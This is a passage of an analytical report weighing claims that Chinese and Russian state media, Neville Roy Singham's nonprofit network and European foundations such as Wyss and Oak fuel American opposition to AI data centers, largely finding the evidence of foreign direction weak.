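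Some of what Alethea found is more pointed than anything in Lyman's report. A Chinese state-owned newspaper published a satellite image of a data center in Gainesville, Virginia, with a warning in English that AI development threatened Americans' physical and financial well-being, according to the *Times* article quoted in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*. This example names a place, addresses Americans and goes well beyond electricity bills. RT ran a segment called "Is resistance futile", about local communities fighting data centers, and spread clips on social media of Tucker Carlson claiming that data centers would leave towns with "no power left for residents". Iranian outlets also raised pollution and alleged links to Israel.

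Alethea also includes Facebook pages with names like "Life in Oklahoma" and "Only in Montana", which anonymous operators in Bangladesh fill with AI-generated pictures attacking data centers. Alethea offers no evidence that a government directs the pages. Masley thinks the operators want clicks, which seems more likely because angry posts about data centers were getting plenty of attention in 2026.

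### Covert Russian operations

The clearest evidence of deliberate deception in Alethea's study concerns Russia, which gets far less attention than China in the American debate. Storm-1516, a covert Russian influence operation, published two invented stories about a data center that the American company Firebird is building in Hrazdan, Armenia. The first appeared on a site made to look like the technology publication TechCrunch and claimed that a magnitude-7.4 earthquake would strike within 35 days. A spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards helped spread it. The second, a fake Gizmodo article published a week later under a real journalist's name, claimed that the Hrazdan site's power and cooling could not support the project.

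No American outlet had made the claims in these stories, because they were false, and someone forged two publications to spread them. The stories certainly look like a campaign against a project in Armenia, which Moscow has been pressuring as the country moves closer to the West. A false earthquake warning about Hrazdan gives Virginia residents no reason to oppose a data center in their own state.

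In a post titled "America against data centers", Rybar, a pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging app Telegram, complained about humming warehouses, floodlights, water use and rising bills, as American residents had for years. Western authorities link Rybar to a Russian state-owned conglomerate under US sanctions, so there is some basis for suspecting foreign direction. According to the State Department, Rybar also created an X account called "TEXASvsUSA" before the 2024 election to inflame the standoff over the Texas border.

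In the same post, Rybar dismissed OpenAI's June report on fake accounts from China and called the American opposition "organic". Alethea plausibly reads this as an attempt to discredit accusations of interference in advance. It also concludes from Rybar's interest that Russia now treats data centers as a divisive issue comparable to immigration and elections, but one channel's post is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion.

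A third Russian-linked source, Portal Kombat, is a network of hundreds of websites in dozens of languages. Its sites accused "hastily built techno-warehouses" of stealing fresh water from rural and suburban communities. Together with the Rybar and RT material, this suggests that people working for Russian interests saw resentment of American data centers as worth encouraging.

### How many Americans saw it

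This evidence doesn't show how many Americans read or watched the material. Alethea gives no audience figures for the state media or the Russian operations, and the *Times* wrote that the effect on public opinion "remains to be seen". Alethea warns of stalled permits and radicalized opposition, but it names no permit that stalled because of foreign content. It also asserts that a hundred AI-narrated videos shown in the same zip code can move opinion where a single one can't, which may be right, but it cites no case. Alethea's customers are companies that worry about such threats, and its study ends with an offer to help them.

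Even good audience figures would not be enough to estimate the effect of the foreign coverage. Someone who saw the Carlson clip on an RT channel could easily have seen it directly from Carlson, and someone who read Lin's article could have learned about PJM's shortage from PJM. A researcher would have to find people who encountered the argument only in the foreign coverage.

Both sides now accept that the opposition did not start abroad. Alethea writes that foreign state actors "did not create this grievance". Jessica Brandt, who worked in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under President Biden, told the *Times* that these actors were exploiting American debates, not manufacturing them. According to Roth, Lyman acknowledged "an organic opposition" when he spoke to the paper, but said an inorganic one exists alongside it.

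The Chinese articles did get some attention in Washington. Capelouto reported that after the Free Beacon wrote about them in late April, the head of the pro-technology group American Edge Project cited its story as a sign that Beijing was trying "to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". On 1 May, the Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026) covered nearly the same list of *Global Times*, *China Daily*, CGTN and RT items, and Lyman's report followed on 18 May. The evidence in all of these places was mostly the same few articles, though a reader who saw the allegation repeated might have thought the evidence was growing.

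## The nonprofit network funded by Neville Roy Singham

Viewers of a CodePink video about a Utah data center see an American antiwar group, and they would have to look up tax filings or old news stories to learn that a businessman in Shanghai has provided part of its money. The Singham network is therefore potentially a more serious concern than the state media, which publish under their own names. Lyman's best evidence of ties to the Chinese government also involves this network, although most of that evidence concerns subjects other than data centers.

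### Singham and his money

Neville Roy Singham, a 72-year-old American, held far-left views long before he became rich. In 1972 he took a job at a Chrysler plant in Detroit as an activist for a Black nationalist group with Maoist politics, and according to Lyman, the FBI investigated him two years later. He later founded Thoughtworks, an IT consulting company in Chicago, and advised the Chinese technology company Huawei from 2001 to 2008. While he still owned Thoughtworks, he praised China's combination of markets and long-term planning.

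In 2017 Singham sold the company to a private equity firm for $785 million, according to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated under federal agent and tax laws* (2026). Around the same time he moved his business operations to Shanghai and began giving very large sums to left-wing nonprofits and think tanks. He also married Jodie Evans, a co-founder of CodePink.

The usual figure for his American giving is about $278 million to six nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, which Lyman takes from a review by Fox News Digital. Masley lists the largest recipients:

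- The People's Support Foundation received more than $167 million.
- The Justice and Education Fund received more than $68 million.
- The People's Forum, a New York group that holds classes and organizes protests, received more than $22 million.

The People's Support Foundation and the Justice and Education Fund mainly pass money on to other groups. Together they took in about 85% of the total, so the $278 million is a poor guide to how much anyone spent on publishing, let alone on publishing about data centers. The count also stops in 2023, when only a few places were fighting over data centers. (Lyman happens to give the same figure, $278 million, for the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's gifts to an unrelated American fund, and the two are easy to confuse.)

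Singham could have afforded these gifts himself. They add up to a little over a third of Thoughtworks' sale price, and he had owned nearly all of its common stock. The size of the gifts is therefore no reason to suspect another source of money, though it doesn't rule one out.

CodePink's share is small by comparison. In a November 2025 letter to the Justice Department, Senator Cotton put it at over $1.4 million since 2017, or about 25% of the group's funding. Singham is also married to one of CodePink's founders.

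### What the *New York Times* found

Most of what the public knows about the network comes from a *New York Times* investigation by Hvistendahl, Fahrenthold and colleagues (2023), *A Global Web of Chinese Propaganda Leads to a U.S. Tech Mogul*. It opens with a protest against anti-Asian hate crimes in London's Chinatown in November 2021, where men aligned with the organizers attacked activists who supported the Hong Kong democracy movement. The reporters found that one of the organizers, No Cold War, was part of a well-funded campaign to defend China, though it looked like a loose collective of American and British activists. They traced the money to Singham.

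Some of the money had passed through nonprofits whose addresses were mailboxes at UPS stores in Illinois, Wisconsin and New York. Evans or former Thoughtworks employees headed these nonprofits. The groups that received the money shared staff and offices and reposted each other's material hundreds of times. They also interviewed one another's representatives without telling the audience that the groups were connected.

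The reporters also reported that Singham shared his Shanghai office with the Maku Group, a media company that aims to teach foreigners about China's achievements, and that in July 2023 he attended a Communist Party workshop on promoting the party abroad. Chinese state media accounts had reposted people and groups in his network 122 times since February 2020, or about three times a month.

This is good evidence that the groups coordinate with each other and that Singham is close to Chinese propagandists. It does not include an instruction from a Chinese official or a payment from the Chinese government to Singham. In the case of Maku, Singham was the one who provided money, nearly $1.8 million.

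Singham told the *Times* that his own beliefs guided him, and denied that he worked for or would "follow instructions of any political party or government". His long history on the left makes this plausible, though he could sincerely hold his beliefs and still take direction from people who share them. The People's Forum had publicly defended his funding as early as December 2021, calling him "a Marxist comrade who sold his company" and saying he had given most of his wealth to nonprofits. After the *Times* article, CodePink and the ANSWER Coalition, another antiwar group, defended the network in a letter, which China's state news agency Xinhua promptly publicized.

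The media watchdog FAIR (2023) compared the investigation to McCarthyism and summed up its findings as a tech mogul liking China. Liking China is legal, and the reporters had not shown that anyone gave Singham orders. But the comparison doesn't address the complaint about disclosure. An outlet misleads its audience when it interviews people its funder supports without disclosing the connection, regardless of where the funder lives.

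### Which publications are about data centers

The table lists the main publications behind Lyman's claim of "nearly five years" of hostile content, and the Utah video that Fox News added when it covered his report.

| Date | Publisher | Publication | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Tricontinental | *Big Tech and the Current Challenges Facing the Class Struggle* | Technology companies and US limits on chips |
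| April 2023 | Tricontinental | *You Are Reading This Thanks to Semiconductors* | Chip export controls |
| January 2026 | CodePink | *The War Intervention* | Data centers and the military |
| 27 March 2026 | Tricontinental | *Breaking the Stranglehold* | Chip export controls |
| 27 March 2026 | Peoples Dispatch | *Kill Chain* | AI in the war on Iran |
| May 2026 | CodePink | Video about a planned data center in Utah | Data centers |

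Only CodePink's two items are mainly about data centers, and the earlier one came out four months before Lyman's report. The "nearly five years" is how long the network has been campaigning over chips. More than half of American voters already opposed a data center in their area by January 2026, when CodePink published its article.

Tricontinental takes Beijing's side on chips. Its 2021 dossier accused the United States of using its control over semiconductors to "delay or even block China's progress". Lyman stresses that this was a year before Washington restricted exports of AI chips. However, Washington had already cut off much of Huawei's supply of advanced chips in 2020, so Tricontinental did not need inside knowledge to raise the subject. The 2023 newsletter opened by quoting Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who said that Washington was "abusing export control measures".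 Lyman says the newsletter "parroted" the official position, which seems fair, although the newsletter named the official it was quoting.

Many people who oppose chip controls support data centers, so opposition to chip controls and opposition to data centers are not necessarily one campaign, even though chips and data centers both affect who leads in AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the AI chips in American data centers, has argued publicly against the controls. The Moratorium Act would also prohibit exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, and Masley points out that this would include China. The bill that Lyman sees as the campaign's goal would therefore do the opposite of what Tricontinental wants on chip controls, the subject it has written about longest.

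CodePink's January article is stronger evidence for Lyman because in it a group with money from Singham opposes particular American projects and gives the rivalry with China as a reason. The article names two of Meta's data centers, Hyperion in Louisiana and another in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and presents the fight against them as part of resisting "the new Cold War on China". Lyman adds that the phrase had appeared in Xinhua's August 2023 article about the letter defending the network. But CodePink had co-written that letter, so Xinhua may have been repeating CodePink's language. The group No Cold War had also been using much the same slogan as its name since before the London protest.

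Masley calls the network "incredibly skeevy" and accepts that it is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, but he finds little sign that it affected the data center debate. He writes that its material came out after people were already angry, added no new arguments, and seems to have found few readers. The Utah video had only a few hundred likes when Fox covered it, and nobody has published figures showing a large audience for the rest. The newspaper of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, whose leaders overlap with those of Singham-funded groups, was writing about data centers and electricity bills by July 2025, but local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects months earlier.

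### Two articles on the same day

Lyman offers one argument of his own for coordination. On 27 March 2026, Tricontinental published its article on chips and Peoples Dispatch published its Iran article, which attacked Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's targeting tool, Maven Smart System. Lyman writes that "same-day publication across two sister outlets" is often a sign of a coordinated messaging operation.

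The match is less surprising the more often the outlets publish. Peoples Dispatch, a news site, posts new articles on most days. Tricontinental publishes a newsletter about once a week (the one Lyman cites from April 2023 was the seventeenth of that year), as well as dossiers and studies. Almost anything Tricontinental publishes will therefore come out on the same day as something on Peoples Dispatch.

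A match between two articles that both mention AI is less common, but it would still happen fairly often by chance. If Peoples Dispatch published only two articles a month about AI, on random weekdays, a Tricontinental article about technology would have about a one in eleven chance of sharing a date with one of them. Over ten such articles, the chance of at least one match would be about 60%. The real chance was probably higher in March 2026, because the United States was at war with Iran and an antiwar site had an obvious reason to write about military AI.

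The two articles also have different messages. One argues that China is overcoming the chip controls, and the other condemns American companies for their part in a war. Neither argues against building data centers in the United States.

Lyman doesn't really need this inference, because the *Times* had already shown that groups in the network coordinate. Even if the two editors had agreed on the date, that would show only that two outlets with the same funder talk to each other, not whether anyone in Beijing was involved.

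### The case against NewsClick

The most direct accusation that Singham's money comes from the Chinese government was made in India. Singham had funded NewsClick, an Indian news site, and the *Times* reported that the site had included Chinese government talking points in its coverage. Delhi police investigated and, in October 2023, arrested NewsClick's founder, Prabir Purkayastha, under an anti-terrorism law. Press freedom groups condemned the arrest as an attack on an outlet that criticized the Indian government.

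In the body of his report, Lyman writes that the police charge sheet named the Chinese government as the network's "ultimate paymaster". In India, police use a charge sheet to present their accusations to a court after an investigation, and the defense has not yet had a trial at which to answer this one. In his conclusion, however, Lyman uses the phrase "judicially identified", which presents the accusation as a judge's finding. Senator Tom Cotton went further in a letter to the Justice Department, which Masley reprints, writing that "various investigations have found" that China is the paymaster. All of these statements seem to go back to a single police force's accusation.

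In May 2024, India's Supreme Court ruled that Purkayastha's arrest was invalid because the police had not given him the grounds for it in writing, and he left jail. The court did not decide where the money came from, so the ruling doesn't clear NewsClick of the charge. The prosecution continued, but no conviction is publicly known, nor any court finding that the Chinese government supplied the money.

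The police also allege that Singham's emails show him pressing NewsClick's staff to adopt China's account of Covid-19. If the emails are genuine and the police have described them fairly, they would show that Singham intervened in the coverage of an outlet he funded. They would not establish that a Chinese official had asked him to do so, and they do not concern American data centers.

### FARA's test of agency

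Lyman calls the lack of enforcement under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) "a policy choice rather than an evidentiary gap". Whether he is right depends on what makes someone an agent under FARA.

Under the act, an agent is a person who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and does certain kinds of work in the United States, including trying to influence the public or the government on policy. A foreign principal can be a government, a political party, a company or, in most cases, a person who lives abroad. Some kinds of work are exempt, and a criminal conviction requires proof that the person broke the law willfully.

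The word "request" makes this broader than most people's idea of an agent, because it doesn't require a contract or a salary. In 1982 a federal appeals court, ruling on an Irish American fundraising group, placed a request "somewhere between a command and a plea". In *Court Documents and Retroactive Registration Show Continued Focus on Expansive FARA Enforcement*, the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Justice Department's approach in 2022 as an expansive theory of agency based on such requests. Its examples include Christina Pushaw, a political aide who registered belatedly for work she had done for Mikheil Saakashvili, a former president of Georgia, and John Allen, a retired general whom investigators suspected of lobbying for Qatar. In both cases, a particular American was working, or allegedly working, for a particular foreign principal.

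Agreeing with a foreign government does not make someone its agent. A newsletter editor who quotes a Chinese foreign ministry statement about chips because she finds it persuasive is not an agent. She may be one if she prints it at a ministry official's request, even if she already agreed with it. Lyman's evidence about Tricontinental is consistent with either case, and nobody has published evidence of such a request to Tricontinental.

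However, FARA might apply to the network even without Beijing's involvement. The law treats an American citizen abroad as a foreign principal unless his permanent home is in the United States, and Singham lives in Shanghai. Prosecutors could therefore argue that he is a foreign principal and that a group campaigning at his request is his agent. Senator Chuck Grassley apparently left this possibility open in April 2025, when he asked the Justice Department whether The People's Forum and CodePink had to register. He cited their reported connections with Singham as well as with the Chinese state and the Communist Party (Grassley 2025). A FARA case based on Singham's own requests would be easier to prove, but it would establish only that he directs the groups he funds, not that a foreign government does.

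Lyman may be partly right about policy. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage by foreign government actors. That could explain why prosecutors had not charged anyone in the network. But the gap in the evidence would exist under any enforcement policy.

### The grand jury investigation

Six weeks after Lyman complained of inaction, news outlets reported that federal prosecutors were investigating Singham. Fox News reported it first, and the *Washington Examiner* confirmed it through a source on 29 June 2026, in Crozier's *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*. Prosecutors from the US Attorney's office for the Southern District of New York have put the case before a grand jury, which decides whether to bring federal charges.

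Reports differ on the suspected crimes. *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (2026), an early July news story republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, listed wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. According to the story, hundreds of millions of dollars allegedly moved from Shanghai into the United States through defunct shell companies and a Goldman Sachs charitable fund.

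Two weeks later, CBS News gave a somewhat different account. Its sources said the investigation began with possible FARA violations and grew into a criminal tax inquiry. Prosecutors want to know whether Singham unlawfully moved money through nonprofits he controls, and whether he lied on their annual tax forms. These accounts could all be true, since an investigation can cover several crimes and change direction. Grand jury proceedings are secret, so the reporters relied largely on anonymous sources.

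The investigation was still under way on 13 October, according to Fox News' *CodePink launches China tour as grand jury investigation into Singham network funding continues* (2026). No charge against Singham is publicly known. In September 2025, after meeting the US Attorney for Washington, D.C., Representative Anna Paulina Luna predicted that the Justice Department would charge him under FARA.

An investigation is weak evidence of guilt. A grand jury can demand bank records before anyone has shown that a crime probably took place, and it normally hears only the prosecutors' side. Charges would be more informative, but what they revealed about foreign influence would depend on the offense. False statements on a tax form would be serious and might show that Singham hid where money came from or went, but they would not show who chose the subjects of CodePink's articles. In a FARA case, prosecutors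 would have to identify a foreign principal, and it would matter a great deal whether they named Singham or a Chinese official. None of the suspected crimes in these reports involves data centers.

### Influence without instructions

The best argument for worrying about the network is that the Chinese government could get much of what it wants without giving orders, just as it can from the editors of a state newspaper. Singham lives and does business in China, where the government can make life very difficult for people who displease it. He has also picked groups that mostly share his views, and their staff know what he likes.

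There is some evidence that Singham's money, or the relationships that came with it, changed what people published. CodePink used to be highly critical of China's human rights record, but it softened its position after Evans and Singham became a couple and his funding began, according to earlier reports cited by CBS News. The South African news site New Frame got most of its money from Singham but did not publicize this. Its editor resigned in 2022 over what he considered soft coverage of China and Russia, and the site closed that July. Some staff suspected they had lost their funding because New Frame had not taken the same editorial line as Singham's other outlets. None of this proves that Singham gave instructions, since Evans could have changed her own mind and New Frame's staff were guessing about his motives. But the evidence is reason enough to be wary of what these groups publish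 about China.

The argument is harder to extend to data centers. CodePink's earlier politics would not have predicted its change of position on human rights in China, but they are enough to explain its opposition to data centers. CodePink has campaigned against the American military for more than twenty years, and by 2026 the military was using commercial AI in a war. Many left-wing and environmental groups with no money from Singham had opposed data centers before CodePink published its article. CodePink would probably have opposed them without his money too, though it might have had less to spend on the issue and might not have brought up China.

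CodePink is open about its sympathies. In October 2026, while prosecutors were examining Singham's finances, it took a group on a 12-day tour of China. According to Fox News, the tour cost between $3,000 and $4,000 a person, and CodePink's website had promised "revolutionary history", high-tech infrastructure and a greeting from "local Shanghai comrades". An official in Cheyenne who read the January article could tell that CodePink objects to American rivalry with China, but would not learn from it that about a quarter of the group's funding had come from sources linked to a co-founder's husband in Shanghai.

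## Money from European billionaires and foundations

Hansjörg Wyss, the best-known donor in Lyman's third channel, is a Swiss citizen who has lived in Wyoming for decades, as Masley notes. He made his fortune from the medical device maker Synthes and funds conservation and left-leaning political groups in the United States. Lyman's other main example is the Oak Foundation in Geneva, which Alan Parker set up with money from duty-free shops. Both have given to groups that oppose data centers, so there is a foreign link, but the donors are private and nobody has produced evidence that a foreign government chose their grants. The main dispute is over how much of the money is related to data centers.

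### From $2 billion to $39 million

Lyman took his figure of "more than $2 billion" from Americans for Public Trust (APT), a conservative watchdog group. APT's executive director, Sutherland, told the House Ways and Means Committee that five European charities had given almost $2 billion to American groups (*Written Testimony of Americans for Public Trust*, 2026). APT had reached that total in October 2025 by adding up grants listed in the charities' annual reports and databases.

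Americans for Public Trust's *Over $2.65 Billion in Foreign Money Influencing U.S. Politics*, published in February 2026, raised the total to $2.65 billion. The whole increase comes from Wyss's two organizations, which APT added to the five charities. Lyman counts six funders, so his "more than $2 billion" is, if anything, too low.

The American Energy Institute (AEI) used APT's data to calculate a much smaller figure, $39 million from foreign donors to 12 groups opposing data centers. The Washington Free Beacon's breakdown names 11 groups but adds up to about the same amount. The table compares the two counts.

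| Donor | All grants to US groups | Grants to groups opposing data centers | Recipients opposing data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | $753 million | $18.4 million | 350.org, Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives, Oil Change International, New York Communities for Change |
| Wyss Foundation and Berger Action Fund | $674 million | $14.0 million | Indivisible, Americans for Financial Reform, Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA |
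| Christopher Hohn and his Children's Investment Fund Foundation | $638 million | $0.2 million | Extinction Rebellion |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | $533 million | About $3.2 million | John Muir Project, 350.org |
| KR Foundation | $36 million | About $3.5 million | Oil Change International, 350.org, Friends of the Earth |
| Laudes Foundation | $19 million | None listed | None listed |
| Total | $2.65 billion | About $39 million | |

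The $39 million is about 2% of $2 billion, or 1.5% of the full $2.65 billion. This share is hard to reconcile with Lyman's claim that "a significant portion" of the money goes to the organizations driving the campaign. The actual share could be higher, because some European money could have reached opponents through intermediaries, and more than 230 groups signed the coalition letter. But Lyman gives no larger figure.

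Wyss and Parker's funding vehicles together gave about $1.43 billion. BPI's press release mistakenly credited them with the whole $2 billion, and a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Foreign influence operations are fueling the anti-data center movement* (2026), repeated the mistake. Senator Tom Cotton's office also published a letter that used the $2 billion figure.

Most of the $2 billion went to other causes, including voter registration, electric vehicles, lawsuits over climate change and research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. ClimateWorks received the most from the five charities, almost $349 million. It passes money on to other organizations and has funded work in 50 countries, according to The Daily Signal's *Watchdog Sounds Alarm on the Left’s Massive Foreign Money Pipeline*. Another $87 million went to Energy Foundation China, a charity registered in California that has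 worked on China's energy sector since 1999. APT counts that $87 million, more than twice what all 12 opponents of data centers received, as foreign money influencing American politics.

Lyman also writes that the money "now flows directly" to the campaign, although the totals cover many years. He describes Oak's share as a decade of giving through 2024. Hohn's foundation provided almost a quarter of the $2.65 billion, but by October 2025, two months before the coalition letter, it had announced that it would stop funding American groups.

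### Why the $39 million is not a data center budget

The smaller figure is more relevant, but it includes all the money the donors gave these groups, whatever its purpose. The Center Square nevertheless reported that foreign billionaires had provided that amount "to the anti-AI data center movement".

The $39 million comes to about $325,000 per group per year if spread evenly over 12 groups and ten years, the shortest period Masley found for most of the donations. If the groups had spent 5% of their budgets on data centers throughout that decade, which is almost certainly too much, the donors would have funded about $2 million of that work. By comparison, Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI, which campaigns for data centers, had about $50 million in cash in August 2026.

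AEI and APT have political interests. AEI's chief executive has acknowledged employing CRC Advisors, a public relations firm whose clients have included Chevron, according to *American Energy Institute (AEI)* by the climate news site DeSmog. DeSmog's *Americans for Public Trust (APT)* describes APT as closely tied to the conservative activist Leonard Leo. Those interests may explain why the two groups looked only at left-leaning donors. The individual grants come from public records and seem to be real, but the groups' inferences from them are weak.

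AEI also argues that national organizations pass support on to local campaigns. The Daily Wire gives the example of a group opposing a data center in the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood of Indianapolis. Such support would be the most direct route from a foreign donor to a local decision. Assessing the claim requires knowing how much money reached Indianapolis and whether it came from a foreign grant.

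### From Wyss to a signature

Lyman's main example begins with a $1,255,000 grant from the Wyss Foundation to the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, a charity that works on banking and consumer protection. Its sister organization, Americans for Financial Reform, signed the coalition letter. Lyman calls this the "cleanest single chain" and writes that it runs from Wyss "almost directly" into the moratorium bill.

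The grant is real, but Lyman dates it to 2024, while Wyss Foundation's *2023 Grants* lists that amount under 2023. He may have the year wrong, or the foundation may have given the same amount again. The foundation had given the Education Fund $1,272,000 in 2022, so it was supporting the charity at this level about three years before the letter. Its other grants in 2023 ranged from $24.1 million for a neuroengineering center in Geneva to $7,500 for an arts group in Vermont.

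The Education Fund gave its sister organization, Americans for Financial Reform, $1.2 million between 2020 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Americans for Financial Reform*, which compiles tax filings. Grantable's *Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund* shows that about $300,000 of that came in 2024. That was roughly a quarter of the sister organization's budget that year, which Impala puts at around $1.2 million. No more than $300,000 of Wyss's money could have reached Americans for Financial Reform this way in 2024, and the real amount was probably lower because the Education Fund has many other donors.

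Americans for Financial Reform then signed a letter with more than 230 signatories. Signing takes almost no money or effort, and the letter would have looked almost the same to Congress without the group's name.

There is also no sign that Wyss paid for work on data centers. The Wyss Foundation's *Grant in the Spotlight* describes the aim of a separate $630,000 grant to the same charity as financial reform. US tax law penalizes private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so the foundation would have taken a legal risk by paying for a campaign to pass a moratorium bill.

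Two other routes the money may have taken seem to support Lyman's argument at least as well. ClimateWorks gave $580,000 to Americans for Financial Reform itself between 2020 and 2022. In 2024 the Sunrise Project, a climate group that has received about $81 million from the European charities, gave the Education Fund $500,000 in general support. But ClimateWorks and the Sunrise Project also have other donors, and these records don't show whose money they passed on.

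Lyman adds that "Wyss-funded Greenpeace" signed the letter too. Wyss's contributions to Greenpeace USA came to $50,000 as of March 2026.

### Oak's grants to four signatories

Oak's connection is more direct because it funded four groups that signed the letter. It gave $7.5 million to the climate group 350.org and almost $6.4 million to the Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives, which opposes burning waste. It also gave $4 million to Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, and $550,000 to New York Communities for Change, a community organizing group.

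Together these grants are about 2.4% of what Oak gave to American groups. Lyman names the four recipients but doesn't report the amounts or what the grants were for. The recipients' main causes suggest that Oak chose them for reasons other than opposing data centers, though a group that fights fossil fuels was always likely to object to gas-powered data centers.

The dates also make it unlikely that Oak was paying for a moratorium campaign. If Oak made all its grants to the four groups by the end of 2024, the last year covered by the total Lyman cites, they came before any national organization had called for a full moratorium. Food & Water Watch, which organized the coalition letter, says it was the first to do so, on 23 October 2025. Some of Oak's earlier grants may still have been paying salaries by then, and Oak may have made newer ones, so its money could have helped the campaign even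 if Oak had never thought about data centers.

### The Belt and Road grants

Lyman goes further with Oak than with Wyss, alleging that Oak has "direct policy and financial ties" to China. He cites a 2019 article by the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, about Oak's grants for "greening" the Belt and Road Initiative. Under this program, China finances and builds ports, railways, power stations and other infrastructure around the world.

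Masley traced one of these grants, a single $1 million payment to ClimateWorks in 2018. For scale, Oak's environment program gave out $65 million in 2019. Oak also supported related work by the World Wide Fund for Nature and, according to BPI, by the Global Environmental Institute, a Beijing nonprofit that works with the Chinese government and has trained its officials.

"Greening" here meant reducing emissions from what China was building. China was then the largest public financier of coal power in the developing world, and Western climate foundations were paying for research and advocacy to persuade its banks and ministries to stop funding coal. A ClimateWorks report, *Decarbonizing the Belt and Road*, warned that if the participating countries' growth remained carbon-intensive, they could account for two-thirds of global emissions by 2050. That would push warming past 2°C even if all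 other countries met their targets.

Oak, a European foundation, was paying to influence Chinese policy, while Lyman's diagram suggests nearly the opposite by connecting Oak to the Chinese Communist Party. A grant for this purpose is not evidence that China influenced Oak, let alone its US grants. Working with officials in Beijing might make a foundation reluctant to criticize them, but nobody has shown that this changed what Oak funded in the United States.

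Masley suggests that the campaign may have worked, since Xi Jinping announced in 2021 that China would build no new coal-fired power projects abroad. That is possible, but China had other reasons to stop, and it is as hard to show that foreign grants led to Xi's decision as it is to show that they led to an American moratorium.

APT makes a more substantial allegation about Hohn's foundation, reporting that its chief executive belongs to an organization overseen by senior Chinese officials, received a "Friendship Award" from one official and holds a position in a Belt and Road environmental coalition. In a February 2026 letter that drew on APT's research, the Nebraska Attorney General asserted that the foundation "has documented ties to the Chinese Communist Party". These ties to Chinese institutions don't show that Beijing directed any grants. Hohn also accounts for only $200,000 of the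 $39 million, the least of the five donors.

### What unrestricted money pays for

A spokeswoman for the Wyss Foundation told the Free Beacon that the foundation "was not involved" in the letter and that its grants to the signatories were "unrelated". The other donors and the recipients did not respond to the Free Beacon. Fox News got no reply from Parker or the organizations in BPI's report. In a *Washington Post* article, several groups named in the report denied any Chinese funding or involvement, according to the NPR story on the China theory. Those denials do not address the claim about European money.

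The Wyss Foundation's reply is probably true, but it doesn't rule out indirect support, because money given for one purpose can free up money for another. Suppose a climate group raises $1 million from its members and receives an unrestricted $1 million grant from a foundation. It spends the grant on rent and salaries, and uses $200,000 from its members to fight a data center. Without the grant, it might have had to drop the fight, so the foundation may have made the campaign possible without knowing about it. Even a grant restricted to river conservation can have this effect if the group would otherwise have paid for the river work itself.

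This reasoning justifies counting general support as a foreign link, and sometimes as a possible cause, but not saying that the donor chose the campaign. Wyss gave more to Indivisible, which organizes protests against President Trump, than to any other group on AEI's list. By the same reasoning, his money "funded" everything Indivisible did, and opposing data centers was only a small part of that. Without his money, the group might have dropped other work and opposed the data center anyway.

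A grant agreement that mentions data centers would be better evidence, as would correspondence in which a foundation asks a group to take up the issue. A large increase in funding soon after a group joined the campaign would also suggest a connection. Nobody has published any such evidence for Wyss or Oak. If a foundation keeps renewing unrestricted grants now that its grantees' opposition to data centers is well known, it will have a harder time claiming that the campaign is unrelated to its funding.

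### Power the Future's wider case

Power the Future's *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) appeared in April, a month before Lyman's report. The energy advocacy group puts Wyss near the top of its funding diagram, but it mainly targets the American environmental movement, which it accuses of using data centers to help Democrats win elections. It concedes that the residents at town halls are real and that their concerns about water and power bills are legitimate, but complains that national groups write the residents' talking points and pay for their lawyers.

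Part of the allegation is well supported, because professional groups have clearly helped the opposition. The Sierra Club has published organizing guides for opponents in Georgia and Wisconsin, and the legal group Earthjustice has worked on cases in several states. A Food & Water Watch organizer told *Wired* that New York's proposed moratorium was "our idea". A town with a lawyer and a ready-made guide has a better chance of stopping a project. But most of the donors Power the Future identifies by name are American, including the candy heiress Jacqueline Mars, who gave at least $100,000 to a Virginia conservation group that opposes data centers.

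The evidence that local groups are using shared talking points is weaker. Power the Future compares materials from three states and finds the wording "too similar to be coincidental", but its examples on energy have little in common beyond their subject: "increasing strain on the grid" in Virginia, "resource- & energy-intensive" in Wisconsin and "maximum power demand of 910 MW" in Georgia.

The first step in Power the Future's chain from Wyss to the Sierra Club is also weak. That step is a $9.5 million grant from the Wyss Foundation to the New Venture Fund in 2019, and the next is the New Venture Fund's $100,000 grant to the Sierra Club Foundation in 2023. The New Venture Fund houses many separate projects, and the Wyss Foundation's grants to it in 2020, 2022 and 2023 were all for one of them, the Andes Amazon Fund. The 2020 grant was also for $9.5 million. If the 2019 grant was for the same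 project, Power the Future has linked money meant for South American conservation to a campaign in Virginia or Wisconsin. It could have cited a more direct link from the Wyss Foundation's own list, which shows $150,000 going to the Sierra Club Foundation in 2023.

### Which of the money is dark

The Oak and Wyss foundations publish the names of their grant recipients, and the sources of their money are publicly known, so their grants aren't dark money.

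Lyman's label better fits Wyss's other vehicle, the Berger Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), although journalists have long identified it with Wyss. It has given about $278 million to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, another 501(c)(4), which pools money from many donors and funds Democratic-leaning campaigns. The Sixteen Thirty Fund gave $3.84 million to the Sierra Club in its 2024 financial year. These payments appear in public records, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the $3.84 million came from Wyss.

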